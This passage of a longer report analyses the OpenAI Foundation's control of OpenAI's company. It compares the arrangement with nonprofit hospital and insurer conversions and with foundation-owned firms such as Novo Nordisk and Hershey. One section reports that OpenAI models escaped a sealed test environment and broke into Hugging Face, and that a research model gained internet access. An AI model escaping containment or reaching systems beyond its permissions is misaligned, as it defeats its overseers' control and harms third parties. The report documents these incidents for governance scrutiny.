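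In September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research center and advised the US government on testing AI models. He attends the company's board meetings but has no vote. The Foundation said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. It said Christiano, who still holds his government post, would recuse himself from any government work related to OpenAI.

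*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), produced by campaigners, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It suggested that Christiano's appointment was partly public relations, since it followed an uproar over safety. Whatever the motive, he has real expertise and is free to oppose management. But only two of the Foundation's 11 directors now sit outside the company's board. If the other nine agree, they can appoint themselves to run the company and outvote both outsiders. Every other member of the safety committee must also be a company director.

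The Harvard chapter suggests that OpenAI's 2023 board was too far from daily business to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react. Directors who sit on both the nonprofit and company boards are less likely to make that mistake, though they may also be less likely to challenge the company.

Other ties complicate their position. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Taylor also runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Such ties are common in Silicon Valley and do not prove that anyone acted badly. It matters whether the directors concerned took part in the decisions, and OpenAI has not published its conflict-of-interest policy.

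The Foundation's finances could also bias its judgment. It holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if the company's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when the public would benefit from caution.

In its 2026 review, the same group found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired staff to give away money. Taylor testified during Musk's lawsuit that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization". His description leaves out the safety role that the agreement gives the Foundation.

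### The hospital test applied to OpenAI

The IRS rulings cover ventures taxed as partnerships, so they do not directly bind OpenAI's new company, which is a corporation, but they are still a useful standard for comparison.

| Power | St. David's, 1996 | OpenAI's nonprofit, 2023 | OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the board | Half of it | Its own board ran the business | All of it |
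| Block a decision | Anything before the board | Anything | Safety matters and some major changes, such as a sale |
| Start something new | Only with HCA's votes | Yes | Only through the company's directors |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Yes | Yes, but staff and Microsoft reversed it | Only through the company's directors |
| Put the mission before profit | Managers had to meet a community standard | In every decision | In safety and security decisions |

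The Foundation has much more power to appoint directors than the charity in the IRS's example, which chose three of five and kept its exemption. But the IRS assumed that the charity would choose community leaders who did no business with the hospital. In the St. David's case, the government complained that two of the charity's appointees were doctors at the partnership's hospitals and had money at stake. Garza thought the complaint might be justified but did not treat it as decisive. By the IRS's standard, most of OpenAI's directors would be doubtful choices, since they serve the business they are meant to oversee.

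The Foundation has more power to block the company's actions than to start new ones. The committee can require extra safeguards, which is more than a veto. But it cannot make the company start a research program, such as one on detecting deceptive models, unless the committee counts the program as a safeguard. To get such a program started, the Foundation would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them. Garza worried about the same weakness at St. David's.

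The charity that lost its exemption in the IRS's example also depended for information on executives with ties to the chain. OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar problem. Kolter is entitled to see everything the company's directors see on safety, but a committee of part-time directors without its own staff can check little of it.

Written duties may also go unenforced, as with the missing charity care reports in Austin. OpenAI has promised to review its *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, and it still did not account for the new corporate structure. OpenAI did not announce a revision until August, after a serious security incident.

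Critics have also emphasized a change in OpenAI's stated mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its latest tax filing, and that every earlier filing had included it. The claim about earlier filings seems wrong, because the 2016 and 2021 filings that Aprill and colleagues quote do not contain the word. The safety rule in the company's charter matters more than the wording of a tax form.

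OpenAI's position has changed most in the nonprofit's power to end the arrangement. St. David's could not leave its partnership without disappearing. The Foundation could sell its shares and survive as a rich charity, but it would then have less influence over the technology it exists to guide. Its best threat is to replace the company's directors, but staff and suppliers could resist that, as they did in 2023, and the 2025 agreement did not reduce their leverage.

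On formal powers, OpenAI would probably do at least as well as St. David's, which satisfied a jury. Garza's practical question is harder to answer in OpenAI's favor, because the Foundation has yet to show publicly that it can win a serious dispute with the company.

### The pauses of 2026

The first serious challenge came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. This looks like the kind of decision the agreement covers. OpenAI later said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation, but it is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

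In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI said it wanted time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security (quoted in Constellation Research, 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests.

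The company has publicly received the credit for all three decisions, and there is no clear sign that the Foundation or its committee ordered any of them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the committee oversees their decisions. The new emergency rules also rely on employees. According to Fortune's August report (2026), internal teams must pause a training run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

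Staff may have had more influence than the Foundation. Several senior safety employees had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In 2023 the threat of resignations defeated a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive. Three years later a similar threat seems to have favored caution, even though many of these employees presumably owned shares. Scarce staff can therefore push a company either way, which counts against any simple version of the Harvard chapter's argument.

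The committee's lack of public credit is weak evidence that it did nothing. It may have pressed for a pause in private, and managers may act sooner when they know a committee can overrule them. The two delays Kolter described became public only because a lawyer questioned him in court. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose each time the committee delayed a model or required safeguards, and to explain why.

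## What happens to charitable assets when a nonprofit becomes a business

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its old claim on the company's profits for shares. This raises the question of whether the nonprofit got a fair exchange, which is separate from whether it can restrain the company. American regulators have asked the same question about fairness for more than thirty years, mostly about nonprofit health insurers that wanted to become ordinary businesses.

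### The rule and the review

A charity must always use its assets for its charitable purpose. Its directors may sell a building or even the whole business, but they must get a fair price, even when the buyers are the charity's own managers, and spend the money on the same purpose. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which sets out the coalition's legal case in full, quotes the clause in OpenAI's founding certificate that makes the nonprofit's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes.

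A nonprofit can sell a building more easily than it can change its charitable purpose. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), the law specialists Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz explain that a court usually has to find the old purpose unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful before it allows a new one, which must be as close as possible to the old. They doubted that OpenAI could pass this test, because investors' dislike of nonprofit control does not make protecting humanity impracticable.

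An official reviewing a conversion has four main things to settle:

1. What is the whole business worth?
2. Does the charity receive that much, whether in cash, shares or a promise to pay?
3. Who runs the organization that receives it, and do they have ties to the business?
4. Does the state consent, and on what conditions?

The official may be an attorney general, an insurance commissioner or another regulator. Buck notes that California's attorney general must consent before a nonprofit sells a health facility. The office holds a public meeting and, where necessary, orders an independent study of the effect on local care. Reviews in other states can be much weaker. Buck quotes Horwitz and the economist David Cutler, who found that the rigor of enforcement "varies dramatically by state".

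The review is also when the state has the most power. When HCA bought Mission Health, North Carolina's attorney general pressed for a contract to preserve existing services. After the hospital became a business, he had few tools apart from that contract, and in 2023 he sued HCA over it.

### Health Net, 1992

Health Net was California's second-largest health maintenance organization, an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors and hospitals. California allowed a nonprofit insurer to become a for-profit company only if it gave its fair market value to charity. Health Net's managers wanted to buy the company themselves, so they would gain from a low valuation.

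The first figure was $108 million, which the accounting firm Ernst & Young calculated under state guidelines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*. Health Net would pay $15 million at once and the rest over 15 years out of its own earnings. It later offered $127 million, and its managers proposed to buy the company for $1.5 million.

Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, accused them of "stealing the public's money". Rival insurers' bids of as much as $300 million were better evidence for that charge. The Los Angeles Times article *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan* reported that one bidder, Blue Cross of California, complained that Health Net's managers dominated the board judging the bids.

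Thomas Sayles, the state's corporations commissioner, announced a settlement in February 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *HMO May Be in Shape to Go Public* (1992) reports the terms. A new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, received $75 million in cash, a further $225 million plus interest over 15 years, and 80% of the shares. The managers paid $1.5 million for the other 20% and all the voting rights, and could not sell their shares for five years.

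A Wall Street analyst thought Health Net might be worth $640 million on the stock market, or 16 times an assumed $40 million in annual after-tax earnings. At that price, the managers' one-fifth stake would have been worth $128 million, about 85 times what they paid. Sayles replied that the foundation would gain four times as much as the managers from any rise in the shares. His arithmetic was right, but it doesn't explain why the managers should have been able to buy their stake so cheaply.

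The foundation's shares turned out to matter more than its cash. Grantmakers In Health puts the original endowment at about $350 million and says that later mergers lifted it above $1 billion. But the shares carried no votes, which soon led to a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that at the end of 1994 the foundation sued the company, by then called Health Systems International, for obstructing the sale of about 8 million shares. Although it was the largest shareholder, the foundation could not easily sell its stock.

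### Blue Cross of California, 1993 to 1996

Blue Cross of California took a route that looks more like OpenAI's. It stayed a nonprofit and moved most of its private insurance into WellPoint, a for-profit subsidiary, keeping 80% of the shares. State assembly member Phil Isenberg proposed a law that would have forced Blue Cross to compensate the public for its years of tax exemption. Blue Cross headed off the bill in August 1993 by agreeing to make charitable payments, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993).

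Blue Cross offered $100 million to a charitable foundation, but the state's corporations commissioner rejected the offer as too low. According to Consumer Reports (2013), Blue Cross agreed after a series of negotiations to distribute all its assets, worth over $3.2 billion. The regulator hired its own consultants to value the company and advise on how to govern the new charities.

The commissioner, by then Gary Mendoza, could insist because WellPoint needed his approval for a $1.89 billion merger with Health Systems International. He approved the merger and the charity plan together in September 1995. Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants’ Deal Off* described how the merger's collapse left the charities in doubt. Blue Cross and WellPoint proposed a new plan in February 1996, which led to the creation of the California Endowment and the California Health Care Foundation that year.

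Even this precedent was less straightforward than campaigners tend to suggest. Under the 1995 plan, one charity would gradually sell the WellPoint shares and pass 80% of the proceeds to a second, which would make grants. The second charity's board would have had 11 newcomers and nine former Blue Cross directors, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, though the state could reject some nominees. Professional recruiters later helped choose the Endowment's board.

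The price was also debatable. Earlier in 1995 the Blue Cross directors had turned down a $4.8 billion offer for WellPoint from a competitor, Blue Shield of California. Four-fifths of that would have been $3.84 billion. But a merger of two big insurers might have faced antitrust objections, so the charity did not necessarily lose the difference.

Isenberg told Governing, a magazine about state government, that it was "preposterous" to think the executives were entitled to the money. WellPoint's lawyer, Tom Gaiser, replied that the charities had benefited from "our good performance". Both were partly right. WellPoint could not have existed without the nonprofit's customers and reputation, and its value had grown quickly under managers who ran it for profit. Because the charity's claim was in shares, it got its part of the growth without anyone having to decide who had caused it.

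### New York and Maryland

In January 2002 New York's legislature let Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield become a for-profit company. The law directed 95% of the charity's proceeds to the state and 5% to a new foundation. The state meant to spend much of its share on raises for health care workers, whose union supported the plan. Consumer groups sued, but New York's highest court rejected their challenge in 2005.

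Higher pay for nursing-home aides is a public benefit, and arguably a more immediate one than a foundation's grants. But a legislature can spend the money in a few years, while an endowment can last for decades. Empire's conversion also shows that a state reviewing a conversion may want the money for its own budget, and the attorney general who negotiates with the nonprofit works for that state.

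In 2003, by contrast, Maryland's commissioner, Steven Larsen, refused CareFirst's $1.3 billion sale to WellPoint. He found that CareFirst's directors had not properly protected the nonprofit's interests or shown that the price was fair. He also objected to the large bonuses executives would receive from the sale. The legislature then tightened the company's nonprofit obligations. The power to refuse a sale helps a regulator bargain over its price, and Larsen's decision made the threat of refusal believable in other states.

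### How OpenAI's exchange compares

In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI rejected the comparison, arguing that no conversion was taking place because the nonprofit would keep control, and that the hospital statute the petition cited did not apply. OpenAI had a point about the statute. No law requires an AI company to give its full value to a new foundation, as California required of Health Net, so the coalition had to rely on the general law of charitable trusts.

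Their point about control is only partly convincing. Blue Cross also had a nonprofit parent that held most of the shares in its business, and California still required it to dedicate that stake to charity. But Blue Cross wanted to turn the parent itself into a for-profit, whereas OpenAI's parent has remained a nonprofit with the same purpose. That is also how OpenAI avoided the court test that Chan Loui and Horwitz described.

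| Case | Who decided | What the charitable side received | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net, 1992 | Corporations commissioner | $300 million in cash and debt, and 80% of the shares | A new foundation |
| Blue Cross of California, 1996 | Corporations commissioner | Over $3 billion in cash and shares | Two new foundations |
| Empire, 2002 | State legislature | All the proceeds | The state (95%) and a new foundation (5%) |
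| CareFirst, 2003 | Insurance commissioner | Nothing, since he refused the sale | The insurer, still a nonprofit |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Attorneys general of Delaware and California, who did not object | 26% of the shares, and a right to more | The same nonprofit, renamed |

The reviewers looked at the price. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent more than a year on the case and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice signed relies on information from OpenAI, including its assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

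Neither document puts a value on the claim the nonprofit gave up, so the public can't compare it with what was received in return. People could at least attempt that comparison when Blue Cross's $100 million became $3.2 billion.

Rival bids had helped to test the insurers' prices, and OpenAI also received one. In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a sham and said it was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not selling control. OpenAI valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion that October, well above Musk's offer, but the company's valuation had risen steeply in between.

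OpenAI must also give the nonprofit free access to the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. Such access would have been of little use to an insurer's foundation. The nonprofit must also notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission. That is short compared with a review that lasted a year in Delaware, but the period starts only when the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

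### The old claim against the new stake

Under the old structure, investors and employees collected returns up to their caps and the nonprofit took everything above them. OpenAI has never published the total of the capped claims, so the table uses an invented total of $1 trillion. The table ignores the issuing of new shares, the nonprofit's right to extra shares, and the nonprofit's own small capped holding.

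| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | Nothing | About $222 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The first two values are investors' actual valuations of OpenAI, $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. If *V* is the value in trillions, the caps leave the nonprofit *V* − 1 and the stake gives it 0.26*V*, so the two are equal at about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit is better off with the stake below that value and with the old claim above it.

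Under the caps, the nonprofit's claim would still have value when the company is valued at $852 billion, because the company might grow, so the table can mislead on this point. Suppose investors reach that valuation because they see a 10% chance that OpenAI will be worth $5 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth $390 billion. The old claim then has a 10% chance of paying $4 trillion, so it is worth $400 billion on average, nearly twice the stake. If instead the company is equally likely to end up at $500 billion or $1.2 trillion, the old claim is worth only $100 billion on average.

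Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely an enormous success was, as of October 2025, and how far the caps would have risen by the time it came. Microsoft's cap was already growing by 20% a year. The petition estimated from reported terms that the nonprofit could expect no profits for years, and then no more than 2% for the foreseeable future.

OpenAI's harshest critics give great weight to scenarios in which the company becomes extremely valuable. In the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely used the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of artificial general intelligence to calculate a value of $30.9 trillion for the company. Under the profit caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit and less than 1% to Microsoft. Lovely also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history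 and thought that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company.

Mowshowitz's second argument is weaker than the first. The nonprofit still appoints the directors, so it needed payment only for the control it lost, mainly its power to put the mission first in ordinary business decisions. The loss of the profits above the caps is more serious. OpenAI's founders created the caps for a future in which one company captured a huge share of the world's income, which is when the public would most need a claim on the money.

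The nonprofit's right to extra shares restores some of this. Lovely cites a report by The Information that the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion. Even with the $1.3 trillion in the table, its total would still be much less than $4 trillion.

OpenAI's lawyers defended the exchange mainly on other grounds. They said the old structure had put off many potential investors and that the nonprofit would get usable money sooner. A charity might sensibly prefer a certain $130 billion to a small chance of trillions. But investors routinely accept such gambles, and a buyer who wants a claim removed should normally pay for the small chance of a huge payoff as well as for the likely result.

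### The largest charity in the United States

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and assets of about $167 billion by the end of the year, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That was more than any other American charity, including Harvard University, Kaiser Permanente's hospitals and the Gates Foundation.

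Published figures for the Foundation's wealth differ because they use different valuations and count different assets. The $130 billion announced in October 2025 is 26% of a company then valued at $500 billion. The $167 billion from a tax filing combines shares worth $140.2 billion with $26.8 billion for the right to receive more shares. Some writers leave that right out, and others multiply 26% by the latest valuation, which gives $325 billion for November 2026.

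The $325 billion figure is probably too high, because each sale of new shares reduces the Foundation's percentage unless it buys some. If the $852 billion valuation in March included the $122 billion that investors put in, they received about 14% of the company and the Foundation's 26% shrank to about 22%. A 22% stake would be worth about $275 billion at November's valuation. These values depend on a price that a few private investors agreed to, and the Foundation could not sell that many shares without lowering the price.

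The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. The California Wellness Foundation awards about $43 million a year from assets of $1 billion, or about $43 for every $1,000, according to its *Our Story*. The comparison is a little unfair because the OpenAI Foundation received its shares only in late October.

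The OpenAI Foundation has spent more since. In March it said it would invest at least $1 billion in 2026, chiefly in life sciences and in protection against AI risks such as biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. It has also pledged $25 billion, without a timetable, for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

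Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why the restructuring did not change this status. American law requires a private foundation, such as the Gates Foundation, to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, but sets no such minimum for public charities. Under that rule, the OpenAI Foundation would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year on its $167 billion in assets, about eight times what it planned to spend in 2026. It would also have to sell shares regularly or persuade OpenAI, which loses money, to pay dividends.

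Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first large round of grants was "an embarrassingly small amount of money". A slow start is understandable, since few organizations could spend billions well within a year of receiving them, and the California Endowment also needed time. The lack of any required minimum matters more in the long run, because nothing obliges the Foundation to speed up.

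### An independent foundation, or one that keeps control

The coalition wanted the nonprofit's assets valued in full and given to charities with no ties to OpenAI, partly because directors who also serve the company may be reluctant to fund research or campaigns that could hurt it. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity told the Chronicle that the Foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" no matter how much it spent. Chan Loui and Horwitz had proposed that if the nonprofit gave up control, most of its directors should have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and the nonprofit should monitor AI companies, including OpenAI.

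The coalition also worries that OpenAI shares make up nearly all of the Foundation's wealth. If the company's value fell by 80%, the endowment would fall by nearly as much, perhaps just when an AI slump had put many people out of work. Members now want the Foundation to diversify.

Some of the coalition's claims went too far. In 2025 Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, spoke of over $300 billion in nonprofit assets, which was roughly investors' valuation of the whole of OpenAI at the time. The Blue Cross precedent doesn't support counting the whole company as charitable assets, because WellPoint's outside shareholders kept their fifth of that company. On the same principle, OpenAI's investors would have kept whatever their contracts gave them.

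OpenAI argues that keeping control lets the nonprofit use the company's technology, as well as its money, for charity. Its lawyers compared the arrangement to Mozilla's, in which a nonprofit foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. Bret Taylor says the Foundation's charitable budget will grow with the business.

One problem with Taylor's argument is that the more the Foundation depends on OpenAI's success, the more money its grant program loses when a model is delayed. An insurer's foundation that had sold its shares could criticize its former parent without losing money. The argument about control is stronger, since the insurers' foundations had no say in how the insurers behaved.

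But the Foundation could give some of its ordinary shares to an independent charity and still choose the board, because the special share carries the power to appoint directors. Neither attorney general's agreement requires such a gift.

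## Trusts and foundations that hold a company's votes

Trusts and foundations had held companies' votes for about a century before the OpenAI Foundation received its special share. The people who cast the votes must serve a stated purpose and may not keep the profits. (The trustees of a data trust, despite the name, look after data and usually have no votes in any company.)

Suppose a bidder offers $15 billion for a company worth $10 billion. A shareholder with 1% gains $50 million by accepting. A trustee who controls the votes gains nothing personally, so she can refuse if she thinks the bidder would close the factory or skip safety tests. But she also loses nothing if she turns down a good offer out of vanity or keeps a poor chief executive for ten years, and the other shareholders can't outvote her.

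How often the trustee clashes with those shareholders depends on the purpose she serves. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use a distinction that the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg drew between companies that earn money for a cause and companies that serve a cause through their own conduct. A foundation that pays for diabetes research out of dividends wants much the same thing as any other shareholder, but a trust that exists to make AI safe may want the company to give up revenue.

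### Who holds the votes

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has two classes of shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds the A shares, each of which carries ten times the votes of a B share, the class that trades on the stock exchange. The A shares make up about 24% of all shares and carry about 76% of the votes. The foundation also holds some B shares, bringing its total to about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. The foundation's four purposes are to provide a stable basis for the company's work, to support medical research, to support diabetes hospitals in Denmark, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter point out that the last three depend on dividends.

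The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, founded a school for orphans in Pennsylvania in 1909, and he later gave it his fortune. The trust that supports the school now has about 80% of the votes in the Hershey Company, and its trustees choose their own successors. The trustees must put the school's finances first, and Hershey is an ordinary company whose directors owe their duty to shareholders, so the trust and the company have similar financial goals under the law.

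The Guardian's owner, the Scott Trust, has a purpose closer to the business itself. John Scott gave up ownership of the paper, then the Manchester Guardian, in 1936 to protect it from inheritance taxes and a future sale. The trust owns the whole business, appoints the editor, and must secure the Guardian's independence in perpetuity. It became a limited company in 2008 but kept its name and purpose. Nobody can take a dividend from it. The paper has often lost money, and an endowment of more than £1 billion, largely from selling a stake in the car-sales site Auto Trader, has covered the losses. The trust protects the Guardian more firmly than anything else it owns. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to the start-up Tortoise Media, despite strikes against the sale by journalists at both papers.

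The Mozilla Foundation moved its Firefox browser into a company in 2005 and owns all of it. Like the Guardian, Mozilla has no outside investors who could press it for profits. But most of its revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. When a US court considered banning such payments in 2025, Mozilla's finance chief testified that a ban might put Firefox out of business. The judge let the payments continue. A foundation with all the votes can still depend on one customer, much as OpenAI's nonprofit depended on Microsoft's computers.

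Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, has no special share. A British educational charity controlled the company until it listed in London in June 2024, and the charity kept a little under half of the stock. Each share carries one vote, so whenever the charity sells shares to pay for teaching children to code, it also gives up influence over the company.

A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital of Bosch, the German engineering group, but has no say in running the business. A separate industrial trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest.

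### What the studies of Danish companies found

Denmark offers the best evidence on these arrangements, because foundations control many of its largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. The economist Steen Thomsen has studied such companies for three decades. In 2004 he and Caspar Rose compared foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange with other listed companies. The foundation-owned companies did no worse on share returns or accounting profits, which is surprising if one thinks a company needs profit-seeking owners.

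In 2018 Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn reported that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. Lower debt helps a company through a bad year, though the company may also pass up an expansion it could afford. The evidence on investment is harder to interpret. Foundation-owned companies do a large share of Denmark's private research, but Novo Nordisk does much of it, and drug companies spend heavily on research whoever owns them.

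Campaigners for foundation ownership often cite Thomsen's work to say that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. A gap that large could appear even if foundations had no effect, because founders choose whether to create one and usually do so after the business has succeeded.

Imagine 100 companies that start in the same year. Seventy fail within 20 years, and the founders of ten of the survivors then give their shares to foundations. Over the next 20 years, half of the foundation-owned companies and half of the other survivors close. Five of the ten foundation-owned companies (50%) reach their fortieth year, compared with ten of the other 90 (11%).

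Comparing companies of the same age removes this distortion but leaves others. A founder who gives away a company may have run it more patiently than most, and a profitable company with little debt is easier to give away. Survival rates also slightly favor foundation-owned companies, because foundations rarely sell, while other healthy companies can disappear from the register when they merge with a rival.

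Hansmann and Thomsen avoided part of the problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. They scored more than 100 Danish companies on "managerial distance", meaning how separate the foundation's board was from the company's. Companies with greater distance earned higher returns on their assets. They suggest that a foundation board with different members judges the company by its results, more as an outside owner would.

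This is awkward for OpenAI, where nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also run the company. But the Danish researchers were measuring profitability. The closest they came to studying how foundation-owned companies treat other people was in 2017, when Børsting and Thomsen reported that such companies had better reputations and steadier employment. The studies give good reason to doubt that a foundation's control ruins a business, but very little evidence on whether it would make an AI developer safer.

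### Hershey's abandoned sale

In July 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they wanted to sell control of the company. More than half of the school's wealth was in one stock, and a prudent trustee is supposed to spread the risk. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion.

People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs, and former executives and the company's main union opposed the sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop it, and a judge issued a temporary order. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. The state then passed a law that required such trustees to consider the effect on the community before selling control.

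In a 2008 article, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the cost of abandoning the sale. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff calculated that shareholders lost about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million lost by the trust. In their view, the attorney general had harmed the needy children he was supposed to protect.

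The figure measures what investors expected buyers to pay, and part of that premium might have come from closing plants in Hershey. Whether this was a loss to the public or only to shareholders depends on whether the town's interests counted. On a strict reading they did not, because the trust's purpose was the school. Fisher acted as though they did, and he won. So even a purpose that seems clear can be disputed when a decision is large enough, and the outcome may depend on a politician. An AI trust's purpose is usually much broader than running a school, which leaves more room for such disputes.

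### Novo Nordisk's new board

By the autumn of 2025, Novo Nordisk was losing ground to competitors in the US weight-loss drug market. It had replaced its chief executive, announced 9,000 layoffs and cut its profit growth forecast three times that year, according to The Sun's *Novo Nordisk to replace majority of board amid governance shake-up*. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding several directors with new skills, but the foundation wanted a far larger change.

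Lund, his deputy and five other directors stepped down, leaving only five of the board's 12 members. An observer with nearly 20 years in the field told Fortune (2025) that he could not recall so large a change at once in a company of that size. In October the Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company. He had been the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced his election on 14 November.

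Some big investors disliked this. According to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained and CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund, voted against. The foundation holds 77% of the votes, so it did not need their support.

In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive and lost their own seats within days, whereas Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced more than half of the company's board and its decision stood. Novo Nordisk's staff did not threaten to leave together, no supplier could shut the company down, and the foundation was acting to restore profits, which investors also wanted. Investors did object to how the foundation acted and to the concentration of power. The episode does not show what would happen if the foundation told the company to sell fewer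 drugs.

It also reduced the distance between the foundation and the company, which Hansmann and Thomsen found valuable. Sørensen now chairs both, so he judges the company on the foundation's behalf while also being responsible for it. The foundation seems to have recognized this problem. Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments, said that he would chair Novo Nordisk's board only for a limited period, and Lars Green replaced him as chair of Novo Holdings.

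### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that took investors' money and then let people the investors had not chosen put a mission first in a way that could seriously hurt the investors. They are OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

The consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The deal gave control of the subsidiary's board to independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about 20 years the two sides settled their differences in private.

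In July 2021 the independent directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organized boycotts, and an activist investor became involved. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. In 2025 it spun off its whole ice cream business.

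Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and caused the sales they had tried to stop. They see the same pattern in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI. They worry that such guardians will do too much and still fail, while other critics expect them to do too little.

In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) puts the fall in Unilever's market value after the announcement at $20 billion to $26 billion. The ice cream announcement does not explain the whole fall, because Unilever also faced rising costs and made an unpopular bid for a drug company's consumer business in the same period. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss. Two failures in three cases are too few to show that such arrangements usually fail.

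Their explanation of why the directors lost is still persuasive. Unilever owned the business and could restructure it to bypass the directors, who could block a license but not a sale of the rights. A guardian with a veto also needs the power to stop the owner from getting around it.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

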